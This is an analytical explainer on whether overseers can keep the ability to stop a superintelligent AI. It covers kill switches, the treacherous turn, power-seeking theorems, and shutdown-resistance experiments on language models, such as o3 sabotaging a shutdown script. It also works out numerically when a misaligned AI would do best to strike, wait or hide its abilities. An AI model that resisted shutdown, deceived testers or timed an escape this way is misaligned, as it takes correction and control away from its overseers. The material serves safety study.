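# Whether human overseers can keep the first move against a superintelligent AI

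## What the first move is and what it takes to hold it

The first move is the ability of overseers to stop or correct an AI before it can make the attempt ineffective. Overseers are the people and institutions with the authority and the means to stop or change an AI, chiefly its developer and governments. They clearly have this ability over most AI systems, because people build the systems, own the machines that run them, and can cut the electricity. It is much less clear that they would have it over a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. This doubt matters most if the superintelligence is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not accept.

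### Why not just switch it off?

Switching off an AI system is a good answer if the system sits in one building. In September 2026, Hall asked several researchers about kill switches for *What even is an AI kill switch?*. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, thought a local cutoff was "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, but that a worldwide cutoff was almost impossible.

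How hard an AI is to stop depends on where it is running. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, explained in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026) that whoever deploys an AI agent (a program that can act on its own) can stop it by denying it computing power. But if someone has used AI to spread a worm, software that copies itself from machine to machine, defenders have to interrupt every copy at the same time, device by device. Papernot also pointed out that even if AI never misbehaves, cutting off its computing power becomes more disruptive as institutions and businesses come to rely on it, because their legitimate work stops too.

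### From Turing to Bostrom

The idea of an off switch as a safeguard is about as old as the electronic computer. In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and added that our species would still feel humbled. In another talk that year, he said he expected machines to take control at some stage, as Samuel Butler had sketched in his novel *Erewhon*. Turning off the power would require somebody to recognise the strategic moments when they came, which Turing's remark doesn't address.

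*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes the assumption that people can always intervene in a machine they built. Wiener's argument applies even if the machine is only faster than its makers, not smarter. Such a machine may finish its task long before people understand how it is doing it, in which case their criticism comes too late to prevent the damage.

Wiener borrowed the medical distinction between paralysis and locomotor ataxia. A paralysed patient cannot move, while an ataxic patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand, because they get no reliable signal about the position of their body. People with a working switch but no timely information are like the ataxic patient: "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". This can happen even when the machine is slow. In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory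 set to maximum output may go bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener's evidence was slight. It came mostly from checkers programs, which after 10 to 20 hours of play and training could beat their programmers but posed no danger. His point about timing does not depend on this evidence, though. He concluded that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to intervene, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

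In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good gave another reason to expect AI to improve quickly. He argued that an AI that could design better AIs would set off an "intelligence explosion", with each generation building the next. People would then need to invent nothing more, provided the machine was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) framed the problem the way most people now discuss it. He argued that the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on gorillas because humans are more intelligent, and that the fate of humans would depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence. But humans have an advantage the gorillas lacked, which is that "we get to build the stuff". The description published with the book says "we get to make the first move", which is closer to the term used here. Bostrom also thought people would probably get only one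 chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent them from replacing it or changing its preferences. He did not claim that a breakthrough was near, and he expected many of the book's points to be wrong.

Developers stop, correct and restart weaker systems all the time, so "one chance" refers only to the first system able to defeat such an attempt. Perhaps nobody will know in advance which system that is. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), an article on international law, contrasts this with climate change, which moves slowly enough to allow some trial and error.

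### Knowing, being able, being willing

To hold the first move, overseers must know in time that something is wrong, be able to stop or correct the AI, and be willing to do it.

In Wiener's ataxia, people lose control because their senses are too slow to tell them what is happening in time. A superintelligence could make this problem worse by hiding the evidence. Druzin and colleagues raise the possibility that it would make concealment its top priority, so that people would not realise it had emerged until any off switch was useless.

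Overseers' ability to stop an AI depends on how far it has spread and what it can act on. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, says an emergency shutdown is possible in theory and in practice when a system is centralised and under its operator's full control. RTL Today reports his view that stopping everything would be much harder in decentralised arrangements, where AI programs have permission to act on other software and machines. The same AI model could fall into either category, depending on the permissions its owners give it.

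Engineers give willingness the least attention, and it may be the weakest of the three. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall that people would have to decide when a shutdown was warranted, possibly before they had all the information. Vermeer thought the incentives ran against using a kill switch even where one was trivial to build, since a shutdown disrupts operations and puts the operator at a competitive disadvantage. An overseer who waits for certainty can lose the first move while still having the physical means to shut the system down.

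All three conditions have a deadline, and it helps to write it down:

**detection time + decision time + execution time < time from the first detectable sign to the point of no return**

The inequality is this reference's own device and doesn't come from the literature. The left side is the overseers' reaction time, which is how long they take to notice the danger, decide on a stop, and carry it out. The right side is the window they have to react, which opens when the AI first does something a watchful overseer could detect and closes at the point of no return. After that point, overseers can no longer stop or correct the AI, even if nothing visible has happened. Decision time is infinite if overseers refuse to act, and execution time is infinite if their switch no longer reaches the AI. If the AI gives no detectable sign before the point of no return, the window has zero length and no reaction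 is fast enough.

In a hypothetical case, an AI that manages a company's computers begins copying itself to machines outside the company. From the time the first odd transfer appears in a log, the AI needs 300 minutes to get enough outside copies running that cutting the company's power would no longer stop it. The staff take 40 minutes to notice the log entry, 90 minutes to reach the managers who can authorise a shutdown and get an answer, and 20 minutes to isolate the machines. Their response takes 150 minutes in total, so the overseers hold the first move with 150 minutes to spare.

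If the same AI works ten times faster and nothing else changes, the 300 minutes shrink to 30, and the outside copies are running ten minutes before anyone notices the log entry. Even doubling the AI's speed would have used up the margin. The staff cannot easily make up the lost time by working harder, because isolating the machines takes 20 of the 30 minutes and leaves ten for both noticing and deciding. This is the basic case for handing some of the noticing, and perhaps some of the deciding, to automatic systems.

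The example overstates the effect of faster thinking, which does not make data move faster down a cable. Overseers benefit from anything physical that an AI has to wait for. If 150 of the original 300 minutes were spent waiting on the network, a tenfold gain in thinking speed would cut the window only to 165 minutes, and the staff would still act in time, though barely.

A misaligned AI with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", is certainly past the point of no return. But an AI could pass that point with far less power. If it had copied itself onto thousands of computers, for example, it might be impossible to remove even if it had no prospect of dominating anything. A forecast of when AI might be able to take over the world could therefore put the overseers' deadline too late.

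### Alignment, races and switches

Whether overseers can stop an AI and whether the AI has good aims are separate questions. Druzin and colleagues set the two side by side:

| | Aligned AI | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseers in control** | The AI promotes human flourishing and people can still direct it | The AI sometimes acts against human interests, and people can correct it |
| **Control lost** | Nobody can direct the AI, but it still improves human welfare | The AI acts against human interests and nobody can stop it |

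The first move is less urgent with a well-meaning AI, since people would seldom need it. Druzin and colleagues even rank the lower-left cell, an aligned AI beyond control, as arguably better than the upper-right one. That ranking holds for someone who already knows which cell they are in, but overseers do not know this. If they keep control, they can repair a mistake about the AI's aims, but if they give up control because they judge the AI to be aligned, they are relying entirely on that judgement. The first move is therefore most valuable while alignment remains unproven.

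The first move is contested between an AI and its overseers, so winning a race between companies or states does not secure it. A company can build superintelligence before all its rivals and immediately lose the first move to its own product. The race does matter for who could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and Bostrom shows that a modest lead might be enough. Suppose each of two projects needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the stage at which self-improvement takes off, then three more to reach strong superintelligence, and one project starts six months ahead. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, before the follower reaches the take-off stage in month 15. A six-month gap is ordinary by historical standards. For six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, from the fission bomb to crewed spaceflight, Bostrom found that the leading superpower was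 between one and 60 months ahead of its rival. Such a lead could be good for safety if the leader used the time to be more cautious, but the lead alone does not keep the leader's AI under control.

A stop switch shortens the time it takes to execute a shutdown, but not the rest of the response time. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar. Druzin and colleagues think it is debatable how well such rules work in practice. A button helps only if overseers know when to press it, are willing to press it, and can still use it to stop the AI.

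### Why most goals give an AI a reason to avoid shutdown

None of this would be very worrying if an AI had no reason to interfere. The standard argument that it would have one is that most goals take time to achieve and go better with something working on them, which an AI can't do while it is off. An AI that plans well enough to see this therefore has a reason to keep running, even without a survival instinct, whether its goal is to cure a disease or to make paper clips.

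Bostrom treats this as one case of what he calls instrumental convergence, in which agents with very different goals would be likely to pursue the same means because those means are useful for a wide range of ends. Druzin and colleagues list other cases from his account. An AI has reason to protect its present goal from being changed, because an AI with a new goal would stop pursuing the old one. It also has reason to become more intelligent and to acquire resources. Protecting the goal matters here as much as staying on, since the first move includes correcting an AI as well as stopping it.

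A little arithmetic shows where the argument bites. Let *a* be the probability that the AI achieves its goal if it keeps running, *b* the probability if overseers shut it down, and *q* the chance that they will try. If the AI leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*. If it could disable the switch at no risk, its chance would be *a*. The gain is *q*(*a* − *b*). Disabling the switch is not free, however, because overseers may catch the attempt and respond. Call that loss *c*. The AI then has a reason to resist when

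*q*(*a* − *b*) > *c*.

The argument therefore has limits. An AI whose task ends at noon loses nothing from a shutdown at one o'clock, so for it *a* and *b* are equal. If accepting a stop is part of what the AI aims at, shutdown no longer counts as failure. This is what designers are aiming for when they try to build a corrigible AI, one that does not resist, evade or manipulate attempts to stop or change it. For a weak AI, *c* is large because an attempt to resist would probably fail. But *c* falls as the AI becomes more capable, so an AI that had good reason to accept shutdown at one level of ability may have good reason to resist at the next, even if its goal hasn't changed. The treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against its overseers once it can win, follows from the same inequality.

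Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, argued in RTL Today that talk of kill switches encourages the misleading idea that the greatest risk is an AI developing a will of its own. He considers growing dependence on such systems a more concrete danger. He is right about dependence, which makes a shutdown more disruptive and people less willing to order one. But the argument from goals requires only that an AI has a goal, which its developers may have given it, and enough foresight to see how shutdown would affect that goal. The argument concerns what a capable planner would have reason to do, and whether a particular AI model plans this way has to be tested.

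### Limiting what an AI can do, shaping what it wants

Bostrom divides the possible remedies into capability control, which limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals.

Boxing is a form of capability control in which developers isolate the AI so that it can affect the world only through narrow channels. Tripwires, another form, are tests or sensors that trigger a stop when the AI shows a specified sign of danger. Developers can also stunt an AI by giving it slow hardware, little memory or limited data. The think tank IEET, in a commentary on Bostrom's chapter, says that too much stunting leaves a dull piece of software, while too little leaves an AI able to overcome its handicaps.

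One of the capability methods works through incentives. Developers build an AI whose final goal is to receive secret number sequences, or reward tokens, which they store safely and can destroy if the AI tries to seize them. The next token is always worth 99% of all the satisfaction the AI can still obtain. If that total is 100, the next token is worth 99 and everything after it is worth 1. In Bostrom's example, the AI has at least a 2% risk of forfeiting the next token if it rebels and a risk below 1% if it cooperates. The expected value of rebellion is then at most 98.02, which is 97.02 from the next token plus the final 1. The expected value of cooperation is about 99, which is more than 98.01 from the next token plus nearly all of the final 1. The AI therefore does better to cooperate, and the same calculation applies to every later token.

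The reward scheme works only to the extent that the AI trusts people to deliver the reward. Bostrom notes that the AI might reasonably doubt that they will, because operators change their minds or fail to recognise good work. Incentives also work only while people can still withhold the reward. Laws, fines and withheld tokens do not restrain an agent that already has a decisive strategic advantage.

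Motivation selection aims to produce an AI that would not misuse its freedom. Developers might write the desired rules or values into the AI directly, but it is hard to say exactly what words such as "harm" cover. They might give it modest aims, such as answering questions while otherwise affecting the world as little as possible. They might specify a procedure by which the AI works out what people would want after long reflection. Or they might start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a human one, and enhance its intelligence, though this could corrupt those motives. Bostrom favours combining methods, such as keeping an AI in a box that it has no wish to leave.

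A box gives overseers more time to act by putting obstacles between the AI and the point of no return, and a tripwire helps them detect a problem and decide what to do sooner. Motivation selection, if it succeeds, removes the AI's reason to head for that point. That would be a much larger gain, but overseers can observe a box or a tripwire far more easily than a motive.

Either kind of safeguard has to be in place before the AI becomes superintelligent. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse new confinement, and one that protects its present goal would resist having it changed, so a safeguard added later would need the AI's cooperation. Developers of most technologies can put off some of this work because they run small trials, expand use gradually and stop if problems appear. Bostrom thinks developers would learn little from such trials of a superintelligence, because it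 could understand that it was being tested and behave well until the test was over.

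## When an AI would strike, wait or submit

A misaligned AI that understands its overseers can switch it off has three options. It can strike now by trying to put itself beyond their reach. It can wait for a better moment, for example by behaving well until a test is over. Or it can submit and keep working under their control for as long as they leave it running. The overseers keep the first move if the AI submits, but they can't tell from its behavior whether it is submitting or waiting.

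### The treacherous turn, premise by premise

In the book excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom illustrates the treacherous turn with a scenario in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians. Engineers respond by making the systems smarter, and the accidents become rarer, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a much more general AI in a sealed environment, finds that it behaves better the smarter it gets, and lets it out. Bostrom argues that this trend can reverse "without warning or provocation" once the AI is strong enough.

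An AI would plan such a turn only if it had goals its overseers would reject, knew they would stop it if they found out, could hide those goals, and expected better odds later than now.

An AI can acquire unwelcome goals without any malice, because developers judge it by how it behaves in training, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour there. If the AI also knows it can be switched off, it has a reason to hide such goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that revealing misaligned goals while people still control an AI's deployment, modification and shutdown "would be self-defeating". It compares an AI that hides its goals to the two elder daughters in *King Lear*, who make extravagant speeches of love while their father is deciding how to divide his kingdom. It is more doubtful that an AI could keep up such a performance, and most of the objections concern this. The expectation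 of better odds gets less discussion, although an AI gains nothing by waiting to strike unless its chances will improve.

Some treacherous turns need less than this. *Scheming AIs* (2023) points out that Bostrom's definition does not require the early good behaviour to be part of any plan. In one of Bostrom's examples, the AI's final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time it does this by being useful and pleasant, because that is the only way it can. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then the AI had nothing to hide, so no test of its honesty, however good, would have caught it.

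There is a little experimental evidence from very simple systems. TrojAI, an American research programme on hidden behaviour planted in AI systems, had a team try to provoke a treacherous turn in small simulated worlds. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the team represented the observer by a signal or a second agent and set the rewards to favour turning. No agent learned the behaviour by trial and error, but the team could easily produce it by tampering with the training data or having the agent imitate examples. These agents were far too simple to reason about their overseers, which limits what we can conclude from their failure, and experiments on present language models are a better guide.

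### What good behaviour is worth as evidence

The treacherous turn implies that testing an AI in isolation cannot establish that it is safe, though this argument perhaps rules out too much. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) compares it with an argument in the philosophy of religion. Some atheists argue that a great deal of suffering seems to serve no greater good, so it probably serves none, and a benevolent and all-powerful God probably does not exist. Sceptical theists reply that human minds are too limited to conclude that suffering is pointless because it seems so, since God may have reasons nobody can see. Bostrom likewise refuses to conclude that an AI is safe because it seems safe, since it may have a longer-term plan than its testers can follow.

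Critics of sceptical theism say it leads to paralysis. Someone who finds a badly injured child in a wood could not tell whether to help, because the suffering might serve some greater good. Danaher sees a similar problem for Bostrom, who suggests that an AI might hide its abilities as well as its goals, for instance by failing some of the harder tests on purpose. If so, a self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing Watson might already be a superintelligence hiding its abilities. Danaher does not choose between two responses to this conclusion. One is to treat it as a sign that the argument has gone wrong somewhere. The argument would then resemble David Hume's point that no number of past sunrises proves there will be another, which is logically correct but which everybody sensibly ignores. The other is to accept the conclusion, in which case people should shut down AI research altogether.

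The comparison with Hume seems too harsh. The treacherous turn gives a specific reason to distrust one kind of evidence, namely good behaviour from an AI that can tell it is being watched, benefits from passing, and can keep up the act. None of those conditions applies to the sun. Suppose overseers put the chance that an AI is misaligned at 20%. An aligned AI would pass their test 99% of the time, and a misaligned AI that is bad at hiding would pass 30% of the time. A pass then cuts the chance of misalignment to about 7%, so the test is informative. If a misaligned AI could mimic an aligned one perfectly and also passed 99% of the time, a pass would leave the chance at 20%.

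So a test may have some value at first, but it loses value as the AI gets better at hiding. The part of Danaher's objection that remains is that overseers may not know how good their AI is at hiding, because it could conceal that ability too. This gives overseers a reason to look for evidence that an AI cannot fake. Bostrom allows that there may be a brief moment, which he calls the conception of deception, when an AI has first realised that it ought to deceive but has not yet covered its tracks. He also thinks it could cover them quickly.

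The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised a different objection to the argument in 2016, which the Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* quotes. He argued that an AI with limited resources would find it much easier to learn to have human values than to learn to fake them, because a web of lies soon gets very complicated. In his scenario, sometimes called the "sordid stumble", a half-capable AI would start deceiving people before it was any good at it, and its mistakes would expose it.

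This objection has some force, since lying takes effort and beginners are usually bad at it. But it applies best to an AI that has to lie continually. The AI with the happy sponsor tells no lies until it thinks of the electrodes, and after that it may need to keep quiet only for a short time. A blunder also helps overseers only if they interpret it correctly. Developers who catch a clumsy deception will probably retrain the AI until they stop seeing it, which might remove the deception or only make it harder to detect. Bostrom imagines an AI that malfunctions on purpose, in some interesting and reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine it will put more trust in the next one. How long AIs would remain clumsy liars depends on how fast their capability rises.

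### What the theorems on shutdown prove

All of these arguments assume that an AI would have something to lose from being stopped. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, proved a version of this for a simplified class of problems called Markov decision processes. In these problems, the world has a finite number of states. At each step the agent picks an action, and the next state depends only on the current state, that action and possibly chance. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns at least as much reward as any other. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.

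The proof is essentially a counting argument. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can settle permanently in one of three states: shutdown, a workshop or a library. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. In two of the six, shutdown has the highest reward, so the agent does best to let itself be switched off. In the other four, it does best to keep running until it reaches the workshop or the library. With a thousand such states, shutdown would be best in only one assignment in a thousand.

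Turner and colleagues take any reward function, shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way, and show that at least as many of the shuffled versions favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it. This is what they mean by "most reward functions". Their example is the video game Pac-Man, where a ghost that catches the player sends it to a "game over" screen. The player could end up in thousands of other situations, but only by staying alive, so avoiding the ghosts is optimal for most reward functions, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

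The theorem has limits, several of which Turner and colleagues state. It covers only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and the policies that AI systems learn are rarely optimal. It also counts every shuffled reward function equally, although developers usually try to pick a good one. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

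A more serious difficulty is that the theorem describes an agent that maximises its reward function, whereas developers normally use rewards to adjust a system during training, and the system may end up pursuing something else. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) makes this distinction, and Turner came to a similar view about his own work. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal explanation of the theorem, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment".

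Later theorems come closer to describing trained systems but still don't fully describe them. Krakovna and Kramar showed in 2023 that an agent which has learned some goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark (2026) observes in *The Veto Variable* that this assumes training produces such a goal, and that it is an open question whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical, arguing that someone who knows nothing about an agent's desires should not give better than even odds that it will act to promote its own survival. Clark's reply relies on the standard argument that an early shutdown is bad for any goal that takes time, but Clark concedes that this establishes only the direction of the incentive and not its size.

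Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. This is a fair objection to anyone who argues from the theorems straight to catastrophe. It matters less for the first move, because overseers can lose that to an AI that only wants to be left running. But the bank example suggests that the next question should be how much an AI would give up to be free of the off switch.

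### The price of a strike

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, built a small model that gives an answer in numbers. An AI earns a reward *r* for every step it keeps running. It values a reward one step later at 99% of the same reward now (a discount factor of 0.99), so a reward 100 steps away is worth a little over a third as much. At each step there is a chance *p* that its overseers shut it down for good, after which it earns nothing. Take *p* to be 1%. If the AI submits for as long as it lasts, its expected total is

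*r* / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.25*r*.

The alternative is to seize control. The AI then gives up the current step's reward and pays a one-off cost *C*, but nobody can ever shut it down, so its total is

0.99*r* / (1 − 0.99) − *C* = 99*r* − *C*.

This AI therefore does better by seizing control if *C* is below about 48.75*r*. It would give up nearly 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a 1% risk.

That result depends largely on how patient the AI is. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown, the AI would seize control only if *C* were at most 3.74*r*. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would not seize control even if *C* were zero and the risk were 50%, because the reward it would miss this turn outweighs the later gain. If *C* is zero and the risk is 1%, the AI seizes control only when its discount factor is above about 0.91. Saklakov also says, citing Turner and colleagues, that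 almost every reward function makes avoiding shutdown optimal. This is a stronger claim than they proved, and it fits poorly with the model, in which a high enough cost makes submission the better choice. The model represents an aligned AI as one for which *C* is enormous, but it does not help designers build such an AI.

The assumption that most needs changing is that an AI's attempt to seize control always succeeds. If success is certain, overseers have more or less lost the first move already and are relying on the AI not to use its advantage, so the interesting cases are those in which the attempt might fail.

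### When failure is possible

Saklakov leaves out failure to keep the analysis simple, but it is easy to add. Let *s* be the chance that a strike succeeds. If it fails, the overseers shut the AI down and it gets nothing. Set *C* to zero. A strike is then worth 99*sr* on average, and it beats submitting when *s* is above 50.25/99, or about 51%. (If striking also cost 10*r*, win or lose, the figure would be 61%.)

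The threshold depends heavily on how likely the overseers are to shut down an AI that is behaving itself:

| Risk of shutdown per step | Value of submitting | The AI strikes if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0*r* | 92% |
| 1% | 50.25*r* | 51% |
| 10% | 9.2*r* | 9% |

An AI that expects to be switched off soon has little to lose by striking. An AI with a 20% chance of winning would submit if the risk of shutdown were 1% per step, but strike if it were 10%. Raising the risk of shutdown can therefore make a weaker AI willing to strike.

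In this model, the AI faces the risk *p* however well it behaves, so the shutdowns that encourage it to gamble on a strike are the ones it cannot avoid by cooperating. Overseers still have reason to shut down AIs that misbehave. If they did so promptly and otherwise left AIs running, they would lower the chance that a strike succeeds without making submission much less attractive. But they may not be able to tell which AIs are misbehaving, and they have reasons of their own to act early.

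### Why waiting can be best

In Saklakov's model, the AI either seizes control immediately or never does. The reason for this result is also its weak point. If a strike now is worth *V*, an AI that waits one step collects *r* and then gets *V*, reduced by the discount and by the 1% risk that it has been shut down in the meantime. Waiting is therefore worth *r* + 0.9801*V*, which is more than *V* only if *V* is less than 50.25*r*, the value of never striking. So if striking is better than never striking, the AI does best to strike immediately.

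That reasoning holds only if *V* stays the same, and Saklakov concedes in a footnote that the analysis would be more complicated if waiting raised the chance of success or reduced the losses from a strike. This is normally the case in a treacherous turn, where the AI waits because it expects to become more capable, gain more access or have more people depending on it.

Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of success today, and the chance rises by one percentage point per step until it levels off at 90%. Striking today is worth 59.4*r*. If the AI waits 30 steps, it can expect to collect about 22.8*r* while it waits, and the strike at the end adds 48.8*r* after allowing for the discount and the risk of an earlier shutdown, for a total of about 71.5*r*. Waiting is better, even though there is a 26% chance that the overseers shut the AI down before it strikes.

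More generally, compare striking now with striking one step later, when the chance of success has grown by *d*. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% shutdown risk, the AI should wait as long as

*s* < 0.51 + 49*d*.

If the AI's chance of success is not growing, the threshold for striking stays at 51%. If the chance grows by half a percentage point per step, the AI waits until it reaches about 75%. If it grows by a full point per step, the AI waits until the growth stops, so the AI that is improving fastest could look the safest.

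Growth also changes the lesson about readiness. Take an AI that starts with a 5% chance of success and gains one point per step, and let the overseers' readiness vary:

- At a 10% risk per step, it strikes once its chance passes about 17%, which happens after 13 steps. It has only a 25% chance of lasting that long, and the strike will probably fail. Overall, it takes control less than 5% of the time.
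- At a 1% risk, it waits 95 steps until success is certain. It takes control 38% of the time.
- At a 0.1% risk, it waits just as long and takes control 91% of the time.

If the AI's chance of winning is fixed, overseers who are quicker to shut it down can provoke a strike from an AI that would otherwise have submitted for good. If that chance is rising, the AI would not have submitted for good anyway, and quicker overseers either shut it down before it strikes or push it into striking while it is weak. The numbers are invented and real overseers would not act at a constant rate, so 5% and 38% are not forecasts. The example still shows that overseers' restraint with the switch is reassuring only if the AI's chances are not improving, which they may find hard to judge.

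### An AI with a replacement on the way

Waiting makes sense only for an AI that expects to be around later. AI developers replace their models regularly, and a model facing retirement may not be able to wait. Suppose the AI in the example has fixed odds, faces a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, and is certain to be replaced after 20 steps. Submitting is then worth about 16.6*r*, and the threshold for striking falls from 51% to 17%. If AIs would act this way, overseers should expect early and rather desperate attempts, most of which would fail. These attempts would be dangerous, but they would also give overseers a warning that they wouldn't get from an AI that waited quietly.

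The argument assumes that the AI cares only about what it achieves itself, but Bostrom suggests that an AI may be indifferent to its own end if it calculates that its programmers will give the next system a similar goal. In the example, if a successor with the same goal takes over at step 20 and faces the same 1% risk, submitting is worth 50.25*r* again and the threshold rises back to 51%. If the AI thinks there is an even chance that its successor will share its goal, the threshold is about 34%. A more capable successor would also have better odds, so the waiting could continue from one model to the next without any single model having to survive.

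It is hard to say how similar the goals of successive models would be. Developers often reuse data and methods, which might pass on an unintended goal, but they also change much between models and would presumably change more if they had caught the last one misbehaving. An AI that is unsure whether its successor would share its goals has a reason to act before it is replaced, while one that is confident of this has a reason to accept shutdown. Overseers therefore cannot take calm acceptance of shutdown as proof that an AI is corrigible.

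## How present AI models behave when faced with shutdown

Calm acceptance of shutdown may prove little, but resistance would be informative, and researchers have been looking for it in language models since 2025. Their results bear on three separate claims: that models sometimes interfere with shutdown, that they do so in order to survive, and that they could succeed against prepared overseers. People often cite evidence for one claim as if it supported all three. For example, a model that disables an unguarded off switch to finish a quiz has interfered with shutdown, but this doesn't show that it acted in order to survive or that it could disable a guarded switch.

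### A maths quiz with an off switch

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, gave models simple maths problems to solve on a computer they could operate. Partway through, a notice warned the model that the computer was about to shut down. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 out of 100 runs.

Palisade had not told o3 to let the shutdown happen. When it added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", resistance became much rarer but did not disappear. Xataka On's *OpenAI Just Demonstrated That AI Systems No Longer Obey Unconditionally* reports that three OpenAI models still resisted in some of their 100 runs: Codex-mini in 12, o3 in seven and o4-mini in one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had interfered nine times without the instruction and Claude 3.7 Sonnet three times, but both complied every time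 once it was added.

Palisade then tried to make the instruction clearer by telling the model to allow a shutdown even if it had not finished, but Codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 12%, because Palisade had also made small changes to the setup that raised resistance. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize a developer's standing instructions, which go in the "system prompt", over a user's requests. Yet the models interfered more often when Palisade moved the instruction to allow shutdown there, and Palisade could not explain why.

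BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited* reproduces the basic result in a one-week project using Palisade's code. In the replication, o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs. Palisade had found 23.4% in 1,000 runs, but the replication had so few runs that the difference could easily be chance. Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports a physical version of the test, in which a language model steered a robot dog around a room and could see a person press a large red shutdown button. The model acted to prevent the shutdown in three of ten trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation.

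### Self-preservation or conflicting instructions?

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, offered a more prosaic explanation. The model has instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, it can't do both, and nobody has said clearly which matters more. They built their own version of the quiz at Google DeepMind and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of these conditions:

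| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown notice | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes precedence over the problems | 100% |
| The same statement, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

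They counted anything except going straight ahead with the shutdown as non-compliance, even an attempt to hand in the answers early, so Gemini's 7% compliance rate does not mean it sabotaged the other 93% of runs. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each, and BlueDot Impact's project got the same result from o4-mini in 100 runs.

The reasoning Gemini wrote before acting supports this interpretation. In 89% of the runs where it failed to comply despite an advance instruction, that reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. One investigator compared Gemini's position to that of a player in an escape room. A player told that taking a key will end the game early will probably assume the announcement is part of the puzzle.

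These results also fit the earlier point that an AI has no reason to resist once its task is done, or if accepting a stop is part of its goal. (A thousand runs without a failure still leave room for a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.)

Palisade responded that clarifying its prompts had reduced resistance but had not eliminated it in every model. One of these prompts told the model to put shutdown ahead of "literally any other instruction". Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's prompts and agreed that they worked less well than the ones they had written themselves. After a later update, Jordan News' *Study Reveals Some AI Models Resist Shutdown* reported that o3 and Grok 4 still tried to override the shutdown instruction, and that Palisade had no strong explanation.

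The two sides disagreed less about motive than their exchange suggests. Replying to a critic of *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade said that a survival drive was only one hypothesis, and one it mostly didn't find convincing. One of its results does suggest such a drive, though. When the prompt warned a model that it would "never run again" after the shutdown, resistance rose substantially in every model Palisade tested. Palisade thought the models had probably recognised this as fiction. In DeepMind's tests, the warning about replacement had no such effect, perhaps because the instructions left the models so little room to resist.

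In the discussion under the DeepMind post, one of the investigators said that resisting shutdown to finish a task was much less worrying than a general tendency to self-preservation, because developers can fix it by stating their priorities. A commenter replied that an AI that concluded anew in each session that staying on would help with its current task would be about as dangerous as one with a lasting wish to survive. Both points seem right for different situations. A clear instruction is an easy and effective remedy where the developer has foreseen the conflict, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not claim that their instruction would work in other cases.

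### Blackmail to avoid replacement

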